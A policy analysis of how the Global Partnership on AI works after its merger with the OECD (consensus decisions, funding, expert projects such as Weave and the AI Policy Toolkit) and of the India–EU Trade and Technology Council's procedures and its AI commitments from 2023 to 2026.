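The summary record of the Belgrade Council in December 2024 (GPAI (2025)) is a rare public account of members dealing with disagreement. Someone at the meeting suggested that the declaration mention the *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The chair, Serbia's science minister Jelena Begović, replied that members had not fully agreed on this during the drafting and proposed keeping to the negotiated text, and the reference was left out. The record does not identify who made the suggestion or which members had reservations, so a government can keep something out of a declaration without defending its position publicly.

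Members can also deal with a disagreement without blocking the text. In Belgrade, where 36 of the 44 member countries sent delegations, one delegation accepted the declaration but added a written note on how it understood "gender", citing the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The chair also accepted a member's proposal to remove the repeated "we" from the start of each sentence, on the grounds that this didn't change the substance.

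### Observers and experts

Companies, trade unions, civil society groups, technical bodies, the three expert centres and the leaders of the expert groups attend the Plenary as observers. They can speak but have no part in its decisions. Other countries and international organisations can attend as observers if the Plenary agrees by consensus.

This limit makes practical sense because the body works by consensus, so anyone with a vote can block a decision. If the association that represents business at the OECD had a vote, it could stop a report on misconduct by AI companies even if every government supported the report. A trade union body could do the same to a report on automation. The old GPAI avoided this problem by allowing majority decisions, and governments would have to restore them before they could safely give outsiders a vote.

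Observers have more influence early in the process. Those on the Steering Group can propose projects and agenda items, and experts discuss drafts before governments approve them. Perset and colleagues thanked people from IBM, Microsoft, the Future of Life Institute and the World Privacy Forum, among many others, as well as the bodies that represent business, unions, civil society and internet engineers at the OECD. The acknowledgements don't show whose comments changed the text.

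Attending a meeting does not guarantee influence over its outcome either. UNESCO had a delegation at the Belgrade meeting, which still left out the reference to UNESCO's recommendation. The meeting's list of confirmed heads of delegation also includes representatives of business, trade unions and the technical community, but nobody from the OECD's civil society council.

Experts and governments are less separate in practice than in the rules. Of the four people who led the expert group behind the incident paper, one worked for the European Commission, two for US government bodies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute) and one for the Jožef Stefan Institute, a research institute in Slovenia. Officials with technical knowledge can make a report more useful to governments. They can also bring their governments' preferences into the work long before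 the Plenary sees a draft. Members without suitable experts to nominate cannot do this.

### What the affiliated brand allows

Experts who want to work outside the official programme can use the "affiliated" brand. Its logo and colours are meant to show a link with the GPAI while making clear that governments haven't approved the work. The concept note doesn't settle what happens if a government objects strongly during the members' three-week comment period. Experts could argue that they are free to go ahead, but they might hesitate to offend a government that nominated them or funds their centre.

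The GPAI brand covers practical projects as well as reports. The concept note mentions a proposed laboratory, an incubator and an academy, and suggests that national research institutes could help test and expand projects in particular regions. Since the GPAI's budget pays for none of this, the arrangement suits a well-funded institute better than an expert working alone.

The Plenary can also bring the expert community's work back into the official programme and, if members approve it, publish it with the GPAI and OECD logos. A group could therefore test an idea independently and seek government support once it had results. A report that criticised a member government would probably have to remain under the affiliated brand.

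### Who sets the agenda

Formally, the Plenary decides what the GPAI works on. In practice, the secretariat has a strong position because it prepares the plan and stays while the chairs change every year or two. In Belgrade, Karine Perset, who co-wrote the incident paper and was then acting head of the OECD's AI division, gave ministers a first outline of the projects for 2025.

The OECD also recommended work directly to ministers. In a speech at the same summit, published as *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), it proposed that the partnership develop a common framework for reporting AI incidents. OECD officials had already largely written a draft, which the Plenary had discussed the month before. Members approved it less than two weeks after the summit began.

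The speech also promoted an OECD database on computing power for AI. Fourteen months later, ministers in New Delhi named live data on computing capacity as one of their priorities. This sequence is what one would expect if OECD officials had considerable influence over the agenda, but it doesn't prove that the secretariat persuaded governments, which may well have wanted the data anyway.

Drafting gives the secretariat further influence over details that few ministers will read. Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible items of information from four sources. Three were the OECD's own: a scheme for classifying AI systems, a portal on product recalls and a monitor of AI incidents in the news. The fourth was an independent database of AI incidents. They kept an item if it appeared in at least three of the four sources or added something essential. Members could have objected to this method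 if they had noticed it. An item that appeared in all three OECD sources qualified automatically, whereas one that appeared only in the independent database had to be judged essential.

Chairs and hosts can add their own projects. Ministers made agriculture a theme in 2023, when India chaired the GPAI, and it was still among their priorities in February 2026. They also wanted the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI to contribute to the Trusted AI Commons, a product of the AI summit India was hosting that week. India no longer chaired the GPAI by then, so hosting the meeting may have given it some influence, or other members may just have liked the ideas.

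### What "equal footing" covers

Under the concept note's broad definition of equal footing, there should be "no distinctions or disparities between members" in how the partnership runs, including its decisions, its programme and the admission of new countries. In the Plenary, this rule gives Senegal the same power to block a report as the United States, and it lets members agree on their own working methods. But the GPAI also operates under the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations, and depends on people and money that OECD countries largely control.

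For the rest of 2024, the concept note gave Steering Group seats to 15 countries and the EU. Only two of those countries, India and Serbia, were outside the OECD. At the time of the merger, the OECD was still arranging for citizens of all GPAI members to be eligible for secretariat jobs. Because the secretariat does the drafting, access to those jobs could matter as much to a country like India as its seat in the Plenary.

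The difference is greatest in the budget, most of which comes from OECD countries. The eight members outside the OECD pay only the flat fee, which is the same for Singapore as for Senegal, and together they contribute EUR 160,000 a year. Any member can also contribute voluntarily to a particular project, which gives richer governments another way to promote the work they want.

Only OECD members adopt the overall OECD budget, so the eight flat-fee members can object to how the GPAI spends its money but have no say over whether the OECD reduces the total. They do, however, get a full veto for a low fee, and an OECD country that pays far more could reasonably complain that this favors the flat-fee members.

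If one of the eight flat-fee members repeatedly blocked a GPAI project, OECD countries could try to pursue it through the Digital Policy Committee instead. That committee has a standing instruction to continue its own work on AI, and the GPAI's papers still carry its reference codes. The flat-fee members have no comparable alternative within the OECD, so their threat to block a project is weaker than it appears under the consensus rule.

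Members' equal footing also does not extend to the OECD AI Principles, which every member has to accept. The OECD Council adopted the Principles and has revised them twice, on proposals from the Digital Policy Committee. India has no vote when the OECD revises the Principles, though it can block a GPAI report on how to apply them.

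## What has the GPAI produced, and who has used it?

Until the merger, most of the GPAI's output came from its experts, who wrote reports and ran small applied projects on subjects such as climate change, data sharing and work. Since July 2024, most of the output under the GPAI's name has been databases and guidance that OECD staff maintain. The experts' projects have a better record of use, but only a few governments paid for them or tried them.

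### From a climate roadmap to a database of electricity use

The GPAI project with the most visible users began in 2021 as a roadmap for using AI against climate change. The GPAI's experts on responsible AI drew it up under the name RAISE and presented it at COP26, that year's UN climate conference. They recommended a shared store of data for people building AI to cut carbon emissions, and the UK government agreed to fund one.

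Weave is a free online platform that the GPAI's Montreal centre, CEIMIA, developed with the Centre for AI and Climate. The UK contributed more than £1.2 million, according to CEIMIA's *Rapport d’activités* for the year to March 2025. Smart meters in British homes record electricity use, but researchers had trouble finding and combining the data. Weave gathers the data from the companies that run local electricity networks and puts it into a form that researchers can search and analyse. It holds more than two billion rows from over two million homes, which CEIMIA describes as the largest open collection of its kind in the world.

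People in more than 40 countries have downloaded data from Weave, and programmers have used it at hackathons at Columbia University and the UK prime minister's office. CEIMIA expects better data to help network operators manage demand and rely less on fossil fuels, but it doesn't name an operator that has done so. The GPAI probably made some difference, since the experts' recommendation came before the UK's money and the platform. But the British government was paying for data on British electricity use, and it might have commissioned something similar without international advice.

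### Data trusts and data justice

The UK also paid for work on data trusts. A data trust looks after data on behalf of the people the data describes, and decides who may use it and for what. Working with the Open Data Institute, the Aapti Institute and others, the GPAI's data governance experts reviewed the law on such trusts and studied how they might help cyclists in London, small farmers in India and people displaced by climate change in Peru. By November 2022 the experts had moved on to the Lake Chad Basin, where Thomas Nkoudou, a researcher from Cameroon, was helping them consult refugees and the groups that support them. In their review that month, the experts did not report a working trust in any of these places.

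The same group of experts ran a project on data justice, which concerns how fair the collection and use of data are to communities as well as individuals. Twelve partner organisations in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania held consultations and wrote reports. The project also produced three guides, a video, a bibliography and a ten-page brief for policymakers. The experts planned to begin an awareness campaign among the GPAI's member governments in early 2023, after they had written the guidance.

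CEIMIA's *Activity Report* for the year to March 2024 puts the UK's contribution to data trusts and data justice at C$3.3 million. A year later CEIMIA put it at C$3.6 million. Both figures are well above the C$2.1 million CEIMIA records for Weave, and the money seems to have paid mostly for documents. Slow progress isn't surprising, since data trusts were an untested legal idea, but the comparison suggests that the GPAI found users more easily when it gave them something they could download and work with.

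### Principles for fair work

The experts on the future of work, supported by the Paris centre, first studied how companies were using AI. Over three years, experts and students collected 140 cases from more than 15 countries, partly by interviewing people at the companies. In a related project, the group wrote ten principles for fair work with AI, which apply the OECD AI Principles to working conditions. Under the ten principles, employers should, for example, "strive for equity" and improve safety.

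The experts planned to use the principles as a benchmark for scoring organisations, with a method from the Fairwork foundation, and to study closely how one partner organisation put them into practice. These were still plans when the experts published their review in November 2022, and they didn't name an employer that had adopted the principles.

Where the review should set out the aims of the fair-work project, it mistakenly repeats, word for word, the aims of the project that collected the 140 cases. The error is small, but apparently nobody caught it before publication, and the experts hoped the review would persuade governments to take up their work.

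### Mentors for AI developers

In 2023, the GPAI launched Scaling Responsible AI Solutions, a project that advised teams already building AI products. Mentors helped each team look for bias, protect personal data and plan for growth. For the second round, in 2024, CEIMIA extended the project to West Africa with Canada's International Development Research Centre, which has given C$435,000 for CEIMIA's projects in poorer countries.

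CEIMIA first trained 40 people from Africa as mentors, in a ten-hour, four-module course on the project's tools, AI governance in Africa, how to assess an AI system, and gender equality. About 20 of them now lead the work with the Canadian funder and the African Centre for Technology Studies, while CEIMIA provides technical support. Few GPAI projects have come this close to continuing without the experts who started them. CEIMIA reports that the teams learned to reduce bias and handle data properly, but it provides no before-and-after test of their products.

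### Governments that tried the experts' tools

The experts produced several tools for governments. One was a roadmap with checklists for public bodies that want to share their data with AI developers while protecting privacy. Three governments tested it: Jigawa State in Nigeria, Türkiye's Digital Transformation Office, and AGESIC, Uruguay's agency for electronic government. CEIMIA used what it learned to improve the roadmap. Of the three countries, only Türkiye belongs to the GPAI, so the tool may have appealed more to governments outside the partnership than to the members that approved the project.

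Singapore contributed C$1.5 million to a project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse sensitive data without exposing it. The experts chose pandemics and city transport as test cases, and CEIMIA reported an introductory demonstration in the year to March 2024. Singapore also provided technical support for an online portal that helps small companies judge how ready they are for AI and find suppliers. France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested the portal.

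CEIMIA counts 87 outputs from its whole project portfolio since 2021 and says more than 60 organisations have "tested or adopted" them (translated from French). The projects were worth C$12.1 million in total, including about C$4 million in start-up money. The UK and Singapore account for about four-fifths of the money in CEIMIA's list of outside contributions.

The figure of 60 is the best available for the use of the experts' work, but it combines organisations that tried a tool once with those that rely on it. It also covers projects that CEIMIA ran outside the GPAI, such as one to help people find French-language culture online. It leaves out most users of the work on jobs and small companies, because CEIMIA supported only two of the four groups of experts.

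### What the experts asked of governments in 2022

The experts' review of November 2022 was their main attempt to assess their own work. For each project, they filled in a box headed "impact", which they defined as what the project had delivered and how it served the GPAI's priorities and the UN's development goals. By this definition, a project could count as having an impact even if nobody used its results. The experts named some users in these boxes, such as the four countries that tested the portal, but mostly listed publications, events and plans.

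The experts knew that this wasn't enough. They wanted governments to join the steering groups of particular projects or help expand those projects, and they gave four examples of successful collaboration. The UK government was a partner in three of them (data trusts, data justice and climate data) and Singapore in the fourth. The examples were meant to encourage other members, but they also show how few of the GPAI's then 25 members had become closely involved after two years.

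The experts' requests are partly to blame. In ten of their 12 recommendations, they ask members only to "consider" something, so a minister could accept all ten without changing anything. One is to consider the merits of "either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines", which covers almost every policy a government might adopt.

The experts' other two recommendations were more specific. One was a series of "Grand Challenges", prize contests for responsible AI that would cost from about 250,000 (no currency given) to several million. The other was to develop tools, possibly with UNESCO, for measuring how AI affects progress towards the UN's goals.

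In the review, published the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, the experts warned that large language models were opaque and hard to control, that criminals could use them for fraud and misinformation, and that companies were doing most of the research because of the computing power it required. Yet none of the projects they proposed for 2023 was specifically about such models. They continued with climate, data sharing, work and small companies, although they later addressed one part of the problem in a proposal on detecting AI-generated content.

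### The databases that came from the OECD

The OECD had its own AI programme throughout this period. In 2020 it launched an online observatory, OECD.AI, which it lists in its history separately from the GPAI. The observatory's databases have become part of the GPAI's programme since the merger, so readers can easily credit the GPAI with work it inherited.

The GPAI's largest product is the Policy Navigator, a database of national AI policies. It held 2,297 initiatives and 1,091 documents from more than 80 jurisdictions when the OECD built a new tool on top of it, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. National officials submit the entries, which they and OECD analysts check. The OECD doesn't assess whether the policies work.

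Entries can also be out of date even after being checked. An official added an entry on the GPAI itself in May 2026, and an analyst updated it nine days later. The entry (OECD, 2026) still describes experts as working in the four groups that the GPAI set up in 2020, though ministers had agreed almost two years before the update to merge them with the OECD's.

The catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI is aimed at developers as well as officials. It builds on a framework published in the OECD's *Tools for trustworthy AI*. Anyone can submit a tool, and software also collects popular projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and uses ChatGPT to help label them. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* shows 14 additions from the first 12 days of November 2026. They range from software that verifies that a processor is genuine, made by the chip maker NVIDIA, to a beginner's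 program that checks a spreadsheet for bias.

This variety makes the catalogue useful for browsing but hard to rely on. The OECD says on its page about the catalogue that its staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but in a disclaimer lower down it describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed". Both statements can be true if staff check a tool's description and not the tool itself, but a hurried developer could easily mistake a listing for approval. The OECD removes entries that nobody has updated for two years. It invites users to describe their experience with a tool, which could provide evidence of adoption, but the catalogue's pages don't give a total number of users.

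The newest of these products is the OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) published on 19 February, the day before GPAI ministers met in New Delhi. It combines existing and new indicators to measure each country's AI capabilities and its progress in carrying out the OECD AI Principles. Some of these indicators, such as investment and research output, depend heavily on a country's wealth and its technology companies, so a good result on them would be weak evidence that the Principles had changed anything.

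### The AI Policy Toolkit

The main new product since the merger is the AI Policy Toolkit, which the OECD released under the GPAI's name on 2 June 2026. The toolkit is a website that helps governments see which AI policies they lack and find out what other countries have done. OECD ministers had started the work at their annual meeting a year earlier.

An official begins with a questionnaire in six parts, on governance, research and investment, computing and energy, data, the use of AI, and skills. Each part takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to the OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit* FAQ page. The official marks each policy as in place, in progress, planned, or absent/unknown. The website skips some advanced questions if the country lacks the basics. It then lists the gaps and suggests priorities, but gives no score. Officials at the design workshops had wanted guidance without a ranking.

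Next, the official picks a gap and sees how other governments have dealt with it. The system searches the Policy Navigator and OECD publications for relevant documents, and three AI models rate each one separately. The system includes a document if at least two models confidently rate it as relevant, and OECD analysts decide the doubtful cases. The official sees up to three examples from countries in the same UN region, or up to ten worldwide, and can ask an AI model questions about one document at a time. The answer appears beside the pages it came from, which makes an invented answer easier to spot.

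OECD staff interviewed officials and development agencies in 14 sessions while designing the Toolkit, and held four workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. Interviewees said that writing a strategy was easier than carrying it out with limited money, staff and legal expertise. The OECD plans factsheets on implementation, but they weren't ready for the first release, so for now the Toolkit helps more with writing a strategy than with carrying it out.

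The first version of the questionnaire also leaves out any policy for which the OECD has no example in its database. A government can therefore learn only that it lacks policies other countries have reported. The OECD acknowledges that it has too few examples from poorer countries, which are the most likely to need the questionnaire. The site works only in English, and the OECD released it without a trial from start to finish, planning a series of tests for the second half of 2026.

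The website records visits and which features people use, but the OECD's documentation and FAQ give no visitor numbers and no example of a government changing a policy after using the site. Such a change would have been a lot to expect in the first few months.

### What the GPAI started and what it inherited

| Product | Origin | Evidence of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weave energy data | GPAI experts' roadmap, 2021 | Downloads in more than 40 countries |
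| Roadmap for sharing government data | GPAI experts | Tests by three governments |
| Mentoring for AI developers | GPAI experts, 2023 | 40 mentors trained in Africa |
| Policy Navigator | OECD observatory | Entries from more than 80 jurisdictions; no reader numbers in the OECD's documentation |
| Catalogue of tools | OECD framework | Frequent submissions; no user numbers on its pages |
| OECD.AI Index | OECD | No user numbers on its launch page |
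| AI Policy Toolkit | OECD ministers' meeting in 2025, then work with GPAI members | No user numbers in the OECD's documentation |

The GPAI's 2026 work plan builds mainly on the OECD items in this list. At the New Delhi meeting in February, GPAI ministers heard how the secretariat was carrying out the plan and picked out six key projects. Four would extend the policy database, the catalogue, the Toolkit, and the OECD scheme under which AI developers report on how they follow the Hiroshima code. A fifth continues the analysis of agentic AI. The sixth, on AI in farming and other sectors, has the clearest link with the old GPAI, whose experts had planned a web portal on AI for small farms.

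Ministers also said that the Belgrade Declaration of 2024 had guided the GPAI in bringing technical developments to policymakers' attention. This claim is hard to test because the declaration is so general that almost any report or database would fit it, including those the OECD was already producing.

### The three centres since the merger

The experts' practical projects continue mostly through the centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, which signed an agreement to work together after a workshop in Paris in May 2024. The centres aim to take an idea through four stages: a workshop to define it, a laboratory to research it, an incubator to put it into practice, and an academy to teach others about it. The Tokyo centre concentrates on generative AI.

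The workshops are the most established stage. Officials and experts spend two days turning a shared problem into a project plan. Nearly 110 people attended the first, in Montreal in September 2023. About 120 attended the second, in Paris, where they worked out ten project ideas on topics such as AI safety and sustainable farming. The third, in Tokyo in May 2025, attracted 140 people from 36 countries. Attendance is growing mainly because the GPAI has more members. Fourteen members took part in Paris and 22 in Tokyo, about half the membership each time.

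It is less clear how many of these ideas have become working projects. CEIMIA's reports give the number of participants, countries and experts at each workshop, but don't record what happened to the ten Paris ideas in the later stages. In February 2026 the centres told ministers about pilot projects, contests and activities for young people, but the published summary gives no figures for any of them.

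### Reports with few readers?

A sceptic could conclude that the GPAI mostly produces documents that hardly anyone reads. CEIMIA published a five-year strategy for AI in Africa in September 2024, and it had almost 300 downloads by the time of CEIMIA's annual report. CEIMIA recorded 95,841 LinkedIn impressions that year, but it had only a rounded total for the organisations that had tried its work and no list of their names.

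Supporters can reply that readership is the wrong measure, because the intended results are shared data and officials who know how to use it. In a post for the OECD (2026) on the Toolkit's launch, Paula Bogantes Zamora described it as a source of options that a policymaker could use the same day, "rather than a library to be read". A checklist for sharing government data needs only a few dozen readers if they are the officials in charge of the data.

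The reply is convincing on shared data. Weave gives researchers data they would struggle to assemble themselves, and the Policy Navigator saves officials from searching dozens of government websites in as many languages. The reply is weaker on trained officials. The people who took the ten-hour course in Africa were mentors for AI developers, not civil servants. Officials have taken part in workshops and pilots and have probably learned from them, but attendance figures can't show whether they did anything differently afterwards.

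Bogantes Zamora set a stricter test, writing that the Toolkit's success would depend on the policies it helped to shape. She expected to be able to cite concrete cases within a year, which means by June 2027. Outsiders will need governments' help to judge the result, because the OECD keeps each country's answers private and ministries don't have to say when they copy a policy from the database.

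## How does the India–EU council work, and what has it done on AI?

The India–EU council consists of a ministerial meeting every year or two, three working groups of officials, and the joint statements that ministers issue. It has no headquarters, staff or founding treaty. At each of their three meetings since 2023, ministers have promised to cooperate on AI. The council has produced more on other subjects, including a signed arrangement on electronic signatures and EUR 60 million of joint research on batteries, marine litter and hydrogen. The official accounts of the latest meeting, in July 2026, don't name any completed joint project on AI.

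### Ministers, officials and working groups

The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement on the establishment of the EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2023) defines the India–EU council as a "high-level coordination platform" that should help put political commitments into practice. The EU was to have two co-chairs, the Commission's executive vice-presidents for digital technology and for trade. By the second meeting the research commissioner had joined them, so each side had three co-chairs. Either side can invite other ministers or commissioners when the subject requires it.

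India's minister responsible for AI doesn't always attend the council's meetings. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, co-chaired the February 2025 meeting. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister in the same ministry, co-chaired in his place in July 2026, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs.

Between council meetings, officials work in three groups. One covers strategic technologies and digital policy, another clean energy, and the third trade, investment and supply chains. The groups meet "as often as necessary" and can divide their work into smaller technical projects. AI belongs to the digital group, which may also deal with 5G and 6G, supercomputers, quantum computing, semiconductors, cloud systems, cyber security, digital skills, online platforms and start-ups. The rules list AI among the subjects the group "could cover", so they do not require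 officials to work on it.

India and the EU were already cooperating on AI through a joint task force before the council existed. The rules allowed the digital group to absorb this task force. The Indian ministry reports that the council has taken over several earlier dialogues, but doesn't say whether the task force was one of them. Some of the council's AI work may therefore continue what officials were already doing, which matters for judging its influence.

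Each side names its own office to coordinate the council's groups and prepare the ministers' meetings. The council therefore has no equivalent of the OECD staff who draft reports for the GPAI, and no shared office keeps a public list of what ministers have promised. Finding out what happened to a promise requires comparing successive joint statements.

The ministers meet infrequently. In May 2023 they planned to meet again in early 2024, Bhat reported in Eastern Eye, but they did not meet until February 2025. They then agreed to hold the third meeting within a year, but it took more than 16 months. Both India and the EU held elections in 2024, which may explain part of the first delay, and the two sides did review the groups' progress in a virtual meeting in November 2023. This is still a slow schedule for AI. ChatGPT had been out for less than six months when the ministers first met and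 for more than two years when they met again.

### How the EU side approves a joint statement

The European Commission needs approval from the governments of the EU's member states before it can agree a joint statement with India, even though such a statement creates no legal duties. This requirement comes from a court case about a Swiss financial contribution.

Switzerland had agreed to help reduce economic disparities in the enlarged EU. When Croatia joined, the Commission negotiated a further 45 million Swiss francs for it. Two Commission members signed the non-binding text in November 2013 without the approval of the Council of the European Union, in which the national governments sit. That Council sued the Commission, with the support of ten governments.

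The Commission argued that the governments had settled their position in 2012, so it could sign a text reflecting that position without asking them again. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Council v Commission* (2016). The judges reasoned that nobody can know a text's final content when negotiations begin, so someone has to check whether the result still serves the EU's interests. That check is a policy decision even if the text isn't binding, and the EU treaties assign such decisions to the Council, which represents the member governments. The judges annulled the Commission's decision to sign but kept its effects in place until a new decision replaced it, to avoid damaging relations with Switzerland.

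The ruling was about signing, but lawyers for the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, drew a wider conclusion in *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016). They advised that governments must give explicit approval before talks open with a particular country and again for the finished text. The judgment supports the first approval less directly, since the judges mentioned the decision to open talks only while explaining why the second was necessary. The lawyers were also interpreting a case that their own institution had just won. The Commission nevertheless sought both approvals for the 2025 statement with India.

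The Council of the European Union's *Second EU-India Trade and Technology Council (New Delhi, 28 February 2025)* (2025) sets out that process almost day by day. Two Austrian Parliament entries in a database of EU documents give the dates for 2026, *Commission’s intention to start discussions with India on a Joint Statement* (2026) and *Third Meeting of the India-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2026).

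| Step | February 2025 meeting | July 2026 meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission gives notice that it wants to negotiate | 23 January | 7 June |
| Member states' officials receive the first draft | 30 January (part of the text) | 19 June |
| Member states' ambassadors agree to the talks | 4 February | No date in the Austrian entries |
| Member states receive later drafts | 12, 20 and 25 February | 6 July, and two on 9 July |
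| Ministers meet | 28 February | 15 July |

In 2025 the Commission sent relevant parts of the text to three groups of national officials, for trade, telecommunications and research. The telecommunications group, which also deals with the information society and was probably the one that saw the AI passage, received its part on 11 February, 17 days before the meeting. The governments' Council formally approved the opening of talks on 18 February, without debate. The ambassadors had already discussed a complete draft by then, so in practice their agreement two weeks earlier had authorised the talks.

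India was still making substantial changes to the trade passages around 20 February. On 25 February the Commission sent out another version, and the ambassadors considered letting governments approve it in writing and letting negotiators adjust the wording afterwards, as long as the substance stayed the same. The schedule was just as tight for the first meeting, when ambassadors approved the 2023 statement the day before ministers met, according to Agence Europe's *EU is strengthening strategic ties with New Delhi through TTC*.

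For all three statements, five to six weeks passed between the Commission's notice and the ministers' meeting. With so little time and 27 governments entitled to comment, negotiators have a good reason to reuse wording that everyone has already accepted. The paperwork also seems to be reused, since the title of an official June 2026 note on preparing the third meeting's statement gives the date of the first meeting.

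The Council of the EU restricts access to the 2026 drafts, so the public can see how many there are but not how they differ. Even the number of drafts is unclear on the Indian side, because the foreign ministry's brief lists who attended each meeting but doesn't explain how Indian ministries agree on a text. If a phrase about AI safety disappears from one statement to the next, outsiders can't tell which side removed it or whether anyone objected.

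### Who sets the agenda and who gets a hearing

Only India and the EU can put items on the agenda. Ministers agree on objectives, and the working groups turn them into projects. The European Commission's departments for trade, digital policy and research jointly gave notice of the first statement, as the Council of the European Union's *Intention to negotiate a non-binding instrument (NBI)* (2023) records. India proposed the second draft of the 2025 statement, which covered more areas of cooperation, and the member states received it well, according to Agence Europe's *Market access, Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, EU tries to find common language*.

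At their summit in New Delhi on 27 January 2026, leaders endorsed the European Union and India's *Towards 2030* (2026), an agenda for the whole relationship that replaced an earlier roadmap to 2025. The new agenda creates no legal obligations or financial commitments. Leaders asked the council to review progress on two of its main parts, prosperity and technology. A separate dialogue between ministers reviews the parts on security and global issues, while senior officials monitor the whole agenda.

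This arrangement splits responsibility for AI between two bodies. The council reviews joint work on language models, training data and testing. But the agenda puts the promise to coordinate on AI in the UN and other international forums under global issues, so the other dialogue is responsible for reviewing it. The council's ministers can still discuss international AI rules, but the agenda doesn't make them answerable for progress on those rules.

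Companies and civil society groups can try to persuade India or the EU to raise a subject. The council's rules provide for "structured and proactive" contact with them at all levels. In practice, they joined universities for a day of events before the 2023 meeting, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2023).

The council has since involved business more formally. In January 2026, leaders agreed to set up a regular business forum whose views would inform all the council's work. In July, the council held a business roundtable alongside the ministers' meeting for the first time. Jaishankar (2026), in *Press remarks by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar*, called it a good experience and hoped to continue it.

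Civil society has no comparable forum. Under the January agenda, its experts are to join new "innovation hubs" for particular technologies, and think tanks are to hold dialogues with officials. Neither arrangement includes a regular slot at the ministers' meetings. For example, a company that sells AI for reading medical scans could use the roundtable to complain about a testing rule, but a patients' group that wanted a stricter rule would have to find a sympathetic official.

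### AI in the three joint statements

In May 2023 the two sides agreed to coordinate within the GPAI and explore cooperation on "trustworthy and responsible" AI, including in research, according to ANI's *India, EU to coordinate within Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) listed coordination in the GPAI first among three initiatives that the digital working group had launched.

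The European External Action Service's *Joint statement on the second meeting* (2025) covers AI in much more detail. Ministers committed to "safe, secure, trustworthy, human-centric, sustainable and responsible" AI and promised to promote this vision internationally. The European AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission agreed to exchange information on open research questions about trustworthy AI. The two sides also planned to work together on large language models and on tools for ethical AI.

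The July 2026 statement drops the long formula and refers to adoption. The two sides agree only to "explore" a joint AI roadmap, which The Tribune's *India, EU reaffirm strategic partnership at 3rd Trade and Technology Council* describes as one of the main results. The European Commission's *EU and India strengthen strategic partnership with third Trade and Technology Council* (2026) gives only one example of possible joint work on AI, which is studying best practices for innovation in fields such as healthcare.

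| | May 2023 | February 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description of AI | Trustworthy and responsible | Safe, secure, trustworthy, human-centric, sustainable and responsible | No such formula; adoption instead |
| Joint work | Explore cooperation, including research | Open research questions, language models, tools for ethical AI | Best practices for innovation, for example in healthcare |
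| Offices in charge | None in ANI's report | European AI Office and IndiaAI Mission | None in the Commission's account |
| Work in other forums | Coordinate within the GPAI | Promote a shared vision of AI | None in the Commission's account |
| Next step | Explore cooperation | Deepen cooperation, including through joint projects | Explore a joint AI roadmap |

The January agenda is evidence that the change in 2026 was not a retreat from safety. In it, leaders promised "trustworthy, sustainable, human-centric AI" and added to the cooperation on safety by bringing in the India AI Safety Institute and naming testing and evaluation as tasks. Ministers may have seen no need to repeat this in July, less than six months later.

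But ministers also use a joint statement to direct officials to the work they want next, and in July 2026 they put more emphasis on using AI than on making it safer. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had a similar emphasis that day. Speaking about the AI summit that India had hosted in February, she recalled a declaration that AI's promise depends on sharing its benefits.

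### What followed from the promises on AI

There is little evidence that India and the EU kept their promise to coordinate within the GPAI. Both would have taken part in its work and in the 2024 merger even without the India–EU council. By February 2025, the joint statement no longer included the promise. The January 2026 agenda has an item on AI in international forums but doesn't mention the GPAI. The two sides may still consult each other before GPAI meetings without reporting it.

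The link between the European AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission has lasted longer. Leaders reaffirmed it in January 2026 and gave it a clearer purpose, "to expand AI safety, testing, and evaluation". The cooperation could become useful if, for example, the offices ran the same tests on a model in Hindi and in German and compared the results. But the Commission's account of the July meeting doesn't mention the link, and neither does *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioners Šefčovič and Zaharieva*. The three officials had good reason to mention a joint test or research paper if there was one.

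Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, didn't mention AI that day. The omission may not mean much, since he left the details of each working group to the other ministers.

Plans for language models have become more specific but have not yet produced a result that ministers could announce. In 2025 ministers agreed only to "enhance cooperation" on them. The January 2026 agenda adds multilingual datasets, data for training AI, and applications in healthcare, farming and climate policy. India and the EU could both benefit from shared language data because each has to provide public services in many languages. However, the agenda doesn't specify who would supply the data, who could use it or when it should be ready.

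The closest ministers came to promising a product in 2025 was joint tools for ethical and responsible AI. The Commission's account of the next meeting doesn't report any. The study of best practices in healthcare is an easier task, since officials could complete it by exchanging presentations.

The strongest AI-related result is the supercomputing project GANANA, though it covers only a small part of what the statements promised. In 2025 ministers described joint supercomputing work on natural hazards, climate change and bioinformatics. In July 2026 they agreed to "reflect on further collaboration", including a coordinated project on the same three subjects. Researchers may be making good progress, but readers cannot tell from the ministers' statements.

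### Signatures, batteries and research money

Other subjects have moved further, some of them from equally cautious beginnings.

| Subject | Early promise | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electronic signatures | February 2025: stress the need for mutual recognition | Administrative arrangement signed in January 2026 |
| Batteries, marine litter and hydrogen | February 2025: about EUR 60 million for joint research | Research at pilot stage by July 2026 |
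| Semiconductors | May 2023: aim for a memorandum by September 2023 | Memorandum concluded; leaders called for its implementation in January 2026 |
| Vehicle charging | February 2025: explore common standards | Decision in July 2026 to set up an innovation hub |
| Horizon Europe | January 2026: explore India's association | Negotiations concluded by November 2026 |
| AI offices | February 2025: deepen cooperation | Wider promise in January 2026; no joint result in the July accounts |

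An advanced electronic signature identifies the person who signed a document online and reveals any later changes. If India and the EU recognised each other's signatures, an exporter in Pune and a buyer in Lyon could complete a contract without posting paper copies. Ministers raised this in February 2025, and the Indian Prime Minister's Office's *List of Outcomes* from the January 2026 summit includes an administrative arrangement on it.

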